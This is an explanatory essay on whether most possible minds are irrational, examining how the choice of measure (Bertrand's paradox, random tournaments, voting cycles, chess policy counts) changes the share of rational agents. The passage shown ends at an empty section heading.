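# Are most possible minds irrational? The problem of choosing a measure over agents

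## The claim and what it means to measure a set of minds

Agent foundations is the part of AI research that studies what an agent is, mostly using mathematics and philosophy. An agent here means anything that turns what it observes into choices, such as a person, a chess program, or a bank's trading software. The field bases much of its idea of a good agent on economics and decision theory, in which a rational agent has consistent preferences and acts to satisfy them. Such agents are easy to describe on paper, but some writers in the field believe that almost no possible minds are rational in this sense.

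The main statement of this belief is David Manheim's post *Most Minds are Irrational* (December 2024). Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, writes that only a "measure-zero subset" of possible minds meets the basic requirements of rational agents. (In mathematics, a measure-zero set is one so small that its size counts as zero.) He adds that none of this is really well defined. There is no agreed list of possible minds, test of rationality, or way to measure what portion of the minds pass it. Manheim offers the post as a step towards formalizing an intuition. He considers it closer to deconfusion, which is research that tries to turn a vague idea into one people can reason about without contradiction, than to AI safety itself.

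He also acknowledges a weakness in his examples. In one, he counts arbitrary preferences between items and finds that nearly all of them are irrational. He notes that every agent would have been rational if he had counted only preferences that rank the items.

### Where the space of minds comes from

Talk of a "space" of minds owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and his essay "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" (2008). Yudkowsky drew a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Larger regions around the dot hold enhanced humans and whatever they might grow into, and the rest is minds in general, including AI systems unlike anything that evolved. He used the map to warn against sweeping statements about minds. Even among only the minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim that all of them do something has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be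 false, and a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true.

The idea predates the essay and goes back at least to 1984, when the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (discussed in Yampolskiy, *The Universe of Minds*, 2014). Sloman hoped that people would stop dividing the universe into minds and non-minds and instead study the similarities and differences between systems.

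A single counterexample refutes a claim about all minds, so Yudkowsky's warning doesn't depend on how much of the space of possible minds the odd ones occupy. Manheim's claim is about that proportion, so it needs a way to measure the space. Yudkowsky's diagram doesn't provide one, because he drew its regions at arbitrary sizes.

Counting minds does not determine what proportion of them are irrational. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one with a favourite number N, copying it with the favourite number N + 1, and repeating this forever. Starting from one rational mind and one irrational mind, the same method gives infinitely many of each.

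Manheim has two reasons to care about the proportion. The first is coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that Yudkowsky and others have discussed. It involves extending a person's preferences to a far larger range of actions and outcomes and making the result consistent, which actual human preferences are not. The second concerns AI agents built to be useful. Developers have reason to want these agents to be rational, because an agent that trades candy bars until it has lost all its money is worse than one that does not. But Manheim thinks a rational agent with an insatiable appetite for some concrete thing is more likely to be an unsafe maximiser.

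Neither motive depends directly on how rare rational minds are. Extrapolating human wishes requires a notion of which consistent preferences are close to a given person's, and assessing the worry about efficient agents requires a forecast of what developers will build. Knowing the proportion of possible minds that are rational might help with either, but only with further argument.

### What counts as rational

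Manheim's example of irrationality is a shopper who would rather have a candy bar than two dollars but who, in exactly the same situation, will sell a candy bar for one dollar. If she starts with $20 and no candy, she buys a bar for $2, sells it for $1, and ends up with $19 and no candy. After ten rounds she has $10. Economists call this a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it with the same goods but less money.

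The pump works because the shopper's preferences form a cycle. She prefers the bar to $2, presumably prefers $2 to $1, and prefers $1 to the bar. This violates transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson (2022) describes the general method in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. In one of the book's examples, a university dean does this to a job candidate using three contracts, and has taken $60 by the time the candidate holds the first offer again.

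The phrase "in exactly the same situation" matters because whether an agent has cyclic preferences depends partly on how finely we describe its options. A shopper who buys a bar when hungry and sells one after lunch does not have cyclic preferences, because a bar before lunch and a bar after lunch are different things to her.

The money pump argument moves from cyclic preferences to exploitation, and from exploitation to irrationality. Critics dispute both steps, as Mongin notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012). An agent that foresees where the trades lead can refuse the next one. The usual reply is that the lost money only illustrates a fault the preferences already have, whether or not anyone exploits them. That may be right, but then the loss is not evidence of the fault, and defenders still need another reason to think cyclic preferences are irrational.

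Mongin also observes that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but who prefers A to C, violates transitivity without any such cycle. In 2010, Gustafsson tried to extend the argument to these cases by replacing the plain options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle from decision theory. Manheim's candy bar example therefore doesn't quite establish his conclusion that rational people need transitive preferences. It would if an agent strictly preferred one option in every pair, as Manheim assumes when he counts preferences, because preferences without cycles would then always be transitive.

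One standard of rationality is that an agent's preferences contain no cycles. This standard covers only what an agent prefers, and an agent that meets it may still pursue its preferences poorly. A standard for conduct needs a goal. We can fix the goal in advance, such as winning at chess, and count an agent as rational if it pursues that goal as well as possible. Or we can leave the goal open and count an agent as rational if its conduct is the best possible for at least one goal. Conduct that meets this weaker standard is called rationalisable.

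These standards can disagree about the same agents. Suppose a machine has three buttons that pay nothing, one dollar and five dollars, and there are three agents, each of which always presses a different one. If the goal is money, only one of the three plays best. If any goal counts, all three do, since the agent that presses the worthless button is ideal for the goal of pressing that button. None of the three can be shown to have cyclic preferences from its behavior, because a single press cannot reveal a cycle. Manheim remarks that pursuing a goal an observer picks after the fact "probably isn't what we mean by rationally pursuing a goal". The any-goal standard excludes no agents until someone restricts which goals count.

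### Measures, metrics and "almost all"

A measure is a rule that gives sets a size. Length does this for stretches of a line, area for patches of a plane, and counting for finite collections. If two sets do not overlap, the size of the two combined is the sum of their sizes. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1, so each set's size is its share of the whole. With a fair die, the set of faces {5, 6} has size 1/3. If the die is loaded so that it lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, the same set has size 3/5.

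"Almost all" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, almost all members of a space have a property if the exceptions have measure zero. Suppose we pick a number between 0 and 1 so that the chance of landing in any interval equals the interval's length. The chance of picking any particular number is then zero, and so is the chance of picking any fraction at all. To show this, we can list the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length 1/20, the second with one of length 1/40, the third with one of length 1/80, and so on. The lengths add up to only 1/10, and we can make the total as small as we like by starting with a shorter interval. So almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are not fractions, even though every interval contains infinitely many fractions. In the loose sense, "almost all" means all but a tiny share, and a property is typical if almost all agents have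 it in this sense.

The strict sense fits Manheim's claim badly. He counts preferences over a fixed number of items, so his space is finite, and if every agent in it has some weight, the rational share is tiny but positive. Moving to an infinite space does not necessarily solve the problem. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs, which are finite strings of symbols and can therefore be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. No probability measure can give every program on that endless list the same weight, because the total would be zero if the weight were zero and infinite if it were positive. Some programs must therefore weigh more than others, and if every program has positive weight, a single rational program gives the rational set positive measure.

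If we measure a share of an infinite set by taking the share among the first n items and letting n grow, the result can depend on the order of the items. In the usual order, ten of the first hundred whole numbers are squares, and a hundred of the first ten thousand, so the share of squares falls from 10% to 1% and approaches zero. If squares and non-squares alternate instead (1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, 16, 6 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but squares make up half of the list.

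A metric, unlike a measure, gives the distance between any two agents, which is zero only if they are the same. For example, if agents face a fixed list of situations, the distance between two of them could be the number of situations in which they choose differently. Manheim would like a metric on agents so that he can talk about the density of rational ones, but he notes a correction from Vanessa Kosoy, an agent-foundations researcher, that a measure is enough for that purpose. A metric alone would not be enough, because it doesn't determine how weight is distributed. The distances between the points from 0 to 1 are the same whether one spreads the weight evenly or puts nine tenths of it below 0.1.

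### Bertrand's paradox

Picking a mind at random still requires choosing a measure. A puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the late 1880s shows why. It concerns the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives are equally probable if one knows no reason to favour any of them.

Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, at random. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? (Bertrand asked for the chance that it is shorter, as Drory points out in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), but the reversed version has stuck.)

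Let the circle have radius 1, so the triangle's side is √3, about 1.73. By Pythagoras, a chord whose midpoint lies at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²). This is more than √3 exactly when d is less than 1/2. The question is therefore how often a random chord passes within half a radius of the centre.

One method is to pick two endpoints at random on the circumference, then turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

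But one can also pick a radius at random, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. Half of the radius lies within 1/2 of the centre, so the answer is 1/2.

We can also choose the chord by picking a point at random inside the circle and making it the chord's midpoint. The points that give a long chord fill a disc half as wide as the circle, which has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

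The three calculations are all correct, but they spread probability evenly over different things. The first uses points on the circumference, the second points along a radius, and the third points inside the circle. The chance that the chord passes within a distance t of the centre is (2/π) arcsin t with random endpoints, t with a random point on a radius, and t² with a random midpoint. At t = 1/2, these formulas give the three answers of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

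Some critics object that the midpoint method fails at the circle's centre, which is the midpoint of every diameter and so doesn't determine a single chord. Drory avoids this by excluding diameters from the puzzle. The centre is a single point with no area, so in this case the measure-zero set can be ignored without changing the answers.

In 1973, the physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known attempt to rescue a single answer. The puzzle leaves the circle's orientation, size and position unspecified, so Jaynes required that the answer not depend on them. The requirements for orientation and size still allow a family of answers, in which the chance of a long chord is (1/2)^q for some positive number q. This is 1/2 when q = 1 and 1/4 when q = 2. To find q, Jaynes imagined long straws falling on a circle on the floor and required that the chances stay the same if the circle moves, which gave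 q = 1. He then threw straws at a circle, and the results agreed.

Drory shows that the same three symmetries also yield 1/3 and 1/4, because what it means to move the circle depends on how the chords are produced, and a different physical procedure turns the same symmetry into a different equation. This seems right, since the straws brought in a method of sampling, which the symmetries were meant to replace. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, uses formal logic to reach a still more permissive result. In the chord problem, Swanson's rigorous version of the principle of indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged, and any answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that.

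Bertrand's paradox arises even when the list of chords is finite, as Churchill and Williams show in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026). If we put 100 evenly spaced points on the circle and list every chord that joins two of them, we get 4,950 chords, of which 1,650, exactly a third, are long. If we instead draw 100 evenly spaced radii, mark 100 evenly spaced points along each between the centre and the rim, and list the chords that have those points as midpoints, we get 10,000 chords, of which 5,000 are long. Both lists are evenly spaced in an obvious sense and count each chord once. The proportion of long chords therefore depends on the choice of list, just as it depended before on the choice of method.

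Another escape is to average over all the methods. Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi and Diederik Aerts proposed a version of this in 2014, and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected that the average depends on a further arbitrary measure over methods. In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi concedes part of the point and proves it as a theorem. If a measure on an interval stays the same however one cuts the interval into equal pieces and shuffles them, then equal pieces have equal weight and the measure is uniform. But the uniform measure changes if one stretches some pieces and squeezes others. For example, squeezing the first half of the interval into the first quarter gives that quarter weight 1/2 instead of 1/4. So no probability measure stays the same under both shuffling and stretching. Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that indifference "cannot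 produce a notion of size out of nothing".

He thinks the average is unique once someone says what is being thrown, because the physical set-up then determines how to measure size: it is 1/2 for a stick that falls across the circle, 1/3 for two pebbles that land on its rim, and 1/4 for one pebble that lands inside. Whether this solves the paradox or shows that Bertrand's question is incomplete is, he thinks, largely a matter of taste. For a measure over minds, it is more useful to call the question incomplete, since nobody has said what would correspond to the stick or the pebble.

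Much the same difficulty arises with agents. Suppose each agent has a caution setting s between 0 and 1 and accepts a certain foolish bet whenever s is below 1/2. If every value of s is equally likely, half of the agents accept. If every value of s² is equally likely instead, a quarter accept. Both calculations describe the same agents with the same behaviour. The phrase "a random mind" is far more ambiguous, since it could mean a random table of choices, a random program, a neural network with random weights, or a randomly chosen person.

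### Three uses of a measure over agents

How much this freedom matters depends on what the measure is for. Sometimes a measure only describes a space of possibilities. For example, someone might list every table of choices an agent could follow in some game, weight the tables equally, and calculate what share of them produce perfect play. The result is a mathematical claim about that list and those weights, and it can be true and interesting even if nothing in the world ever draws an agent from the list. Manheim's thesis, read literally, is a claim of this kind.

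A measure can also set a benchmark of pure chance. The chess program Brutus RND picks a legal move at random. According to the discussion under Manheim's post, it has a rating of 255 on the Elo scale for playing strength and wins only occasionally, against some of the worst amateur programs. Such a program shows how much better a real player is than random choice, though nobody supposes that real players move this way. For that purpose the measure can simply be stipulated, provided that people state it. They could stipulate random choice among legal moves, or random choice among all ways of putting a piece on a square, with an illegal move losing the game. The second benchmark is much weaker, because a player can look impressive beside it without knowing much more than the rules.

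The most demanding use of a measure is to predict what sort of agent evolution, a company or a training run will produce. A measure used this way can be wrong, because it has to match how often the process produces each kind of agent. Manheim acknowledges that people care about "likely or plausible agents" and not only about the full space. He observes that trained models generally do well on whatever score their developers trained them for, and that chess programs written by a language model with chess games in its training data would beat a program that moves at random.

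A result for one of these uses does not carry over to another without argument. Almost all strings of letters are gibberish, but that is no reason to expect gibberish in the next book a publisher prints. A shelf of readable books also doesn't show that readable strings are common. Similarly, even if nearly every table of chess moves loses, the next chess program on sale need not lose, since its makers did not pick it blindly from the tables. Forecasting from the share requires showing that the process that makes agents produces them in roughly the proportions the measure gives. Judging rationality from a benchmark requires adding a standard, because a player can beat a random mover in every game and still play far below the best.

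## Random preferences between pairs of items

Manheim's first calculation concerns agents that consist only of preferences between items. For every pair of items, such an agent strictly prefers one to the other. The post proves its claim only for these agents, in a few lines of counting.

### The count and the measure behind it

Each of k items pairs with k − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent can prefer either item in each pair, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible agents.

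Manheim counts an agent as rational if its preferences contain no cycle. Such an agent must have a favourite item. If it had none, we could start at any item, move to one the agent likes better, and keep going. With finitely many items, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle. Once we remove the favourite, the same argument applies to the rest, and so on down to the last item. Preferences without cycles therefore rank the items from best to worst, and k items can be ranked in k! ways (k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

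Three items allow eight sets of preferences. Six are orderings and two are cycles, so 75% of the agents are rational. The share falls to 37.5% for four items (24 of 64), 2.2% for six (720 of 32,768) and about 1 in 10 million for ten (3.6 million of 35 trillion). Adding an eleventh item multiplies the number of orderings by 11, because the item could go in any of 11 places, but it multiplies the number of sets of preferences by 1,024, because it adds ten new pairs. The share keeps shrinking towards zero as more items are added.

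This count gives every set of preferences the same weight, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin independently for each pair. The result is called a uniform random tournament, because a table of pairwise preferences looks like the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone once. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, call the fair-coin assumption often unrealistic, since players usually differ in quality. Items differ too, yet half of the agents in Manheim's count prefer an apple to $1,000,000, and he writes that he wouldn't believe a person who claimed to.

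Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, criticise a 1973 voting model that also sets every pair at 50–50. They object that it makes all options equally popular and doesn't require individuals to have orderings. The second objection doesn't apply to Manheim, because he is asking whether individuals have orderings. The first is fair, but his agents are irrational because their coin tosses are independent, not because the options are equally popular. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C still tosses a coin to decide between A and C, which can produce a cycle. If the agent instead shuffled the items and preferred whichever came earlier, each pair would still be 50–50, but the agent would always have an ordering.

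### Changing one assumption at a time

Manheim objects to his own count that every agent would be rational if the space contained only orderings. This amounts to replacing the coin tosses with the shuffle. Mixing the two methods can give any share of rational agents in between. If 30% of agents shuffle and the rest toss coins, about 30% are rational for ten items.

Suppose instead that agents may be indifferent. Each pair now has three possible answers, so three items allow 27 sets of preferences. Thirteen of these (48%) are fully transitive: six strict orderings, six with a tie at the top or the bottom, and one in which all three items tie. Only two of the 27 contain a cycle of strict preferences, so 93% pass the test that Manheim applies. In six of the remaining twelve, the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C, a case that the classic money pump doesn't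 cover. In the other six, it prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C.

The results of the two tests diverge quickly as items are added. For ten items with three equally likely answers per pair, about 1 agent in 700 has no strict cycle, while about 1 in 29 trillion is fully transitive. Manheim guesses in a footnote that allowing for items the agent cannot compare would make the rational share larger, though still minuscule. He is right if rationality means having no strict cycle, but if it requires strict preference to be transitive, the share shrinks to about 2 in a billion for ten items.

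We can also keep strict preferences but fix the comparisons that hardly anyone disputes. Suppose the ten items are a candy bar and nine different sums of money, and every agent prefers more money to less. Coin flips then decide only the nine comparisons with the candy bar, which gives 512 possible agents. Ten of them are rational, one for each place the candy bar could take in the ranking. The rational share is therefore about 2%, roughly 200,000 times the share in the original count.

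A less drastic change is to suppose that the items have a true ranking, perhaps the agent's underlying taste, and that each comparison matches it with probability p. For three items ranked A, B, C, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires two correct answers and one error, so its probability is p²(1 − p). The reverse cycle requires one correct answer and two errors, so its probability is p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p), which is 25% for a fair coin, as before, and 9% for p = 0.9.

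Even an agent that gets each pair right nine times out of ten will usually have cyclic preferences over ten items. Ten items contain 120 triples (sets of three), of which about 11 are cyclic on average, and only 2.5% of such agents have preferences that form an ordering. That is far more than the 1 in 10 million when each preference is a coin flip, but for any fixed error rate the share also approaches zero as items are added.

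A few errors can produce many cycles, depending on which pairs they affect. If an agent's only mistake is to swap two neighbours in the ranking, its preferences still form an ordering. If its only mistake is to prefer the worst of ten items to the best, this creates a cycle with each of the eight items in between. A fixed error rate makes both mistakes equally likely, so the agent is as likely to misrank the apple and the million dollars as two similar apples.

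Statisticians usually avoid this with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each item has a positive score and the chance of preferring one item to another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Suppose each item's score is nine times that of the next one down. The agent then orders neighbouring items correctly nine times out of ten, as before, but the odds of a correct answer rise to 81 to 1 for items two places apart and 729 to 1 for three places apart. The average number of cyclic triples among ten items falls from 11 to about 0.2, so at least 80% of these agents have no cycle.

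| How the agent answers, and the test it must pass | 3 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each pair; no cycle | 75% | 1 in 10 million |
| Random ordering; no cycle | 100% | 100% |
| Better, worse or equal, each equally likely; fully transitive | 48% | 1 in 29 trillion |
| Better, worse or equal, each equally likely; no strict cycle | 93% | 1 in 700 |
| Right 90% of the time on every pair; no cycle | 91% | 2.5% |
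| Right 90% of the time on neighbours, more often on distant pairs; no cycle | 98% | at least 80% |

Even the last of these measures supports Manheim once there are enough items. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the scores are evenly spaced in this way, the expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to the number of items, while the total number of triples grows with the cube of that number. With 1,000 items and the scores above, an agent has on average about 26 cyclic triples out of 166 million, but fewer than 1 agent in 700 has none. So almost all agents fail a test that allows no cycles, although a typical agent departs from an ordering in only a few places, and only between items of nearly equal value.

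### Degrees of intransitivity

A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish this agent from one that tosses coins. In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring how consistent a person's comparisons are by counting the cyclic triples. Triples are enough to detect any inconsistency between strict preferences, because every longer cycle contains a cyclic triple. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning shortens any longer cycle until a cyclic triple remains.

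The number of cyclic triples can be calculated from each item's wins, without inspecting every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item that wins s of its comparisons beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these numbers over all items gives the number of acyclic triples, and the rest are cyclic. Five items form ten triples. If the items are in a consistent order, they have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which gives 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 acyclic triples and therefore no cycles. If each item wins twice, five triples are acyclic and the other five are cyclic. The number of cyclic triples is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For ten items, the maximum is 40.

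Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, defined a coefficient of consistence as 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the maximum possible number. It ranges from 0 for a maximally cyclic agent to 1 for an ordering. When fair coins decide the preferences, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average, so with ten items Manheim's random agent averages 30 cyclic triples out of a possible 40 and a score of 0.25. The agent that is right 90% of the time on every pair averages 0.73, and the one that rarely errs on distant pairs averages above 0.99.

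For an even number k of items, a random agent's average score is 3/(k + 2), which falls to 0.003 for 1,000 items. The score falls because the largest possible proportion of cyclic triples drops towards a quarter as items are added, while the proportion in random preferences stays at a quarter on average. Random preferences over many items are therefore about as cyclic as strict preferences can be, even though three quarters of their triples are transitive.

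The maximum number of inconsistent triples also depends on whether ties are allowed. Four items form four triples, and at most two of these can be cyclic if every preference is strict. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to agents that can be indifferent, for which all four triples can be inconsistent at once.

Inconsistency can also be measured without counting triples. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarks that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only reasons of simplicity and convenience for using them. He instead counts the fewest comparisons that must be reversed to get an ordering. The two measures can differ on which of two agents is less rational. An agent whose only mistake is to prefer the worst of ten items to the best has eight cyclic triples but needs only one reversal.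 Another agent, with separate cycles among its top three items, the next three, and the three after that, has only three cyclic triples but needs three reversals.

By Slater's measure, random agents do quite well when there are few items. With four items, every agent that fails Manheim's test would pass it if one comparison were reversed. The best-fitting ordering agrees with about 90% of an agent's comparisons on average, even though only 37.5% of agents have preferences that form an ordering. Random agents do worse with ten items, where at most one in seven can be repaired by reversing five or fewer of the 45 comparisons.

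Some ordering always agrees with at least half of an agent's comparisons, because if one ordering agrees with fewer than half, its reverse agrees with more than half. When there are very many items, even the best ordering agrees with little more than half of a random agent's comparisons. Any given ordering agrees with about half of the coin tosses. There are k! orderings to try, but as k grows, the chance that a given ordering does much better than half shrinks faster than the number of orderings grows. With 1,000 items, the chance that even the best ordering agrees with more than 58% of a random agent's comparisons is less than 1 in 10^200.

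Manheim's conclusion therefore still holds when rationality is treated as a matter of degree, if the coins are fair and there are many items. Typical agents are then far from rational. The conclusion is much weaker for agents that err mainly between similar items. With 1,000 items, almost all of these agents fail the strict test, but they score close to 1.

### Majorities as agents

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how the measure affects cycles in the preferences of groups. A group that decides by majority vote also has a preference between every two options, and this preference can be cyclic even if no member's is. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If there are no ties, Manheim's count applies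 unchanged to majority preferences.

How often the paradox arises depends on how voters get their rankings. The most common assumption is impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three options and a very large number of voters, majority preferences are then cyclic in about 8.8% of cases, well below the 25% for preferences set by fair coin tosses. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) explains that the group partly inherits the order in the voters' own rankings. A voter who ranks A above B probably ranks A high, and so ranks A above C with probability 2/3. A majority for A over B therefore makes a majority for A over C more likely. The difference from coin tosses grows with the number of options. Majority preferences form an ordering in 74% of cases for four options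 and 53% for five, compared with 37.5% and 12% for coin tosses.

The main alternative to impartial culture is impartial anonymous culture, which gives equal weight to every tally, meaning every way of dividing the voters among the rankings. With three voters and two options, a unanimous vote for A has a probability of 1/8 under impartial culture, because all three voters must happen to pick A. Under the anonymous version, A can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes, and each tally has a probability of 1/4. For three options and many voters, the probability of a cycle is the share of the space of possible tallies that produce one. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) finds that the tallies in which a given option beats both others fill 5/16 of this space. The three options together account for 15/16, which leaves 1/16, or 6.25%, for cycles.

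Neither measure is obviously the neutral one, since one spreads probability evenly over voters' choices and the other over tallies, much as the methods in Bertrand's paradox spread chords evenly over different things. In a large electorate under impartial culture, each of the six rankings gets close to a sixth of the votes, so every contest between two options is nearly tied. The anonymous version includes many lopsided electorates, where cycles are less likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that under impartial culture, the chance of the paradox rises to the worst possible level among elections where every contest is extremely close. With three options, the eight possible majority preferences then become equally likely and a quarter of them are cyclic, so the group behaves like one of Manheim's coin-tossing agents.

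One response to this dependence was to treat impartial culture as an upper bound instead of an estimate. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, consider three options and a very large number of voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. They prove that no distribution makes cycles more likely than impartial culture does, unless the distribution's own majority preference is intransitive. They use this result to question earlier simulations in which allowing voters to be indifferent cut the probability of a cycle from 8.8% to 5.6%. Other researchers had attributed the drop to greater realism, but under the theorem's conditions any move away from impartial culture, realistic or not, can only lower the probability.

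The exception matters because the distribution can fall under it without containing a full cycle. Starting from impartial culture, suppose a few voters switch from C, A, B to C, B, A. B now beats A in a large electorate, while C remains tied with both. The results of C's two contests are random, and about 20% of the time C beats B but loses to A, which completes a cycle. The bound also applies only to very large electorates. If half the voters, or very slightly more, rank the options A, B, C and the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B, an electorate of fixed size can have a cycle with probability close to one half.

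List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, is more sceptical and calls impartial culture a "rather unstable limiting case". If a slightly larger share of voters rank the options A, B, C and a slightly smaller share rank them C, A, B, then A and B both beat C in a large enough electorate, so the probability of a cycle tends to zero. If the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox are all slightly more common than the others, the probability tends to one. List thinks deviations of the first kind are more typical, partly because observers have found few real cycles, but he treats this as an empirical question.

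In another model, voters' rankings scatter around a single reference ranking, and a ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to get there from the reference. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that, as voters are added, the probability tends to one that the top option in the reference ranking is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option. With three options and no ties, there is a Condorcet winner exactly when there is no cycle, but with more options the losers can form a cycle even when there is a winner.

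These results all hold the number of options fixed and let the number of voters grow. Liu and colleagues instead fix the number of voters, and prove that with three or more, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as options are added. This holds under impartial culture, and also when some options are more popular than others, as long as the difference in popularity is bounded. They are interested in language models trained on human ratings. Such training often gives each response a single numerical score, and no set of scores can reproduce a majority preference that contains a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) finds that here too, with few voters and many options, some distributions make a Condorcet winner much rarer than impartial culture does.

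Theorists still use the two standard measures. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley estimated that probably more than half of all probability studies in social choice theory had used these measures to calculate the chance of the paradox or how often voting rules elect the Condorcet winner. But researchers are increasingly counting cycles in real ballots. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. Only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free ranked-voting website had one; these polls varied widely in their numbers of voters and options.

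## Random policies in games and decision problems

A preference between two items is a single choice, but a chess player or a robot makes many choices in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Researchers usually describe such an agent by its policy, a rule for what it does in every situation it could face. After counting preferences, *Most Minds are Irrational* examines what share of possible chess players rationally pursue the goal of winning.

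### The chess estimate

Chess has a clear standard of perfect play, which Claude Shannon set out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that also contains the numbers Manheim uses. Because the game must end and neither player has hidden information, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. A perfect player never lets a won position become a draw or a drawn position become a loss.

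Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 available moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves. Manheim assumes that only one of the 30 moves, or at most a few, is best at each turn, and he defines an agent by the move it makes at each of its 40 turns. That gives 30^40 agents, or about 10^59, of which one plays perfectly if each turn has a single best move. Manheim rounds the share of perfect agents to 10^-60. He describes the 30 moves as "reasonable", but Shannon was counting all legal moves, using averages from master games.

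The figure is correct for one game, where it is the chance that a player who moves at random finds a single best move 40 times in a row. But a policy must specify a move for every position the agent could face, not just the 40 that arise in one game. If the opponent always has 30 replies, the agent could face 30 different positions at its second turn, 900 at its third and 27,000 at its fourth. Ignoring positions that arise by more than one route, a perfect policy must choose the best move in 27,931 positions over the first four turns, and less than 1 policy in 10^41,000 does so. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10^43 positions, and he imagined a "dictionary" that lists a move for every one. Such a dictionary is a complete policy, and there are about 30 raised to the power of 10^43 possible dictionaries.

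Tic-tac-toe, which Manheim also mentions, is small enough for us to calculate the difference exactly. Perfect play leads to a draw. The first player has nine opening moves, and the second player has eight replies to each. After a corner opening, only a reply in the centre avoids a forced loss. After a centre or edge opening, four of the eight replies do. A random reply to a random opening is therefore safe one time in three. But if we fill in a table with a random reply to each opening, all nine replies are safe only once in 131,072 tables.

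Manheim's assumption that there is usually one best move errs in the other direction. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves preserve the draw, so all nine are perfect. Shannon's ideal machine likewise picks the best move "or one of the set", and in a lost chess position that set includes every legal move, since they all lose. Nobody knows how many moves preserve the result in an average chess position, but if ten of the 30 did in every position, a random mover would get through 40 turns without an error once in 10^19 games, compared with once in 10^59 if only one did.

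Manheim also considers a game in which an agent may try to move any of its pieces to any square, but loses if the move is illegal. He gives the number of possible first moves as 7 × 10^75. With 16 pieces and 63 other squares for each, there are 16 × 63 = 1,008 possible moves. His number is 16^63, so he seems to have used an exponent instead of multiplying.

Even the correct number changes the result a great deal. If the agent kept all its pieces, 1,008 options at each of 40 turns would allow about 10^120 lists of moves, and the chance of perfect play would fall from 1 in 10^59 to 1 in 10^120. The game and its best moves are the same in both counts, which differ only because one includes illegal moves. Manheim's example of the video game StarCraft has a similar problem. An agent can click on any of nearly 800,000 points on a screen. If every point has the same weight, doubling a unit's width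 and height on screen quadruples the random clicks it receives, so the share of good players depends on how large the units are drawn.

Manheim accepts that the illegal moves bias his count, and he relies instead on the count with 30 moves. He thinks nobody could define away the irrational players, as one could with preferences, because solving chess is computationally infeasible. But infeasibility makes perfect policies hard to find, which is a reason to expect few perfect players in the world, and doesn't determine how much weight those policies should have in a space of possible policies.

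### Imperfect play

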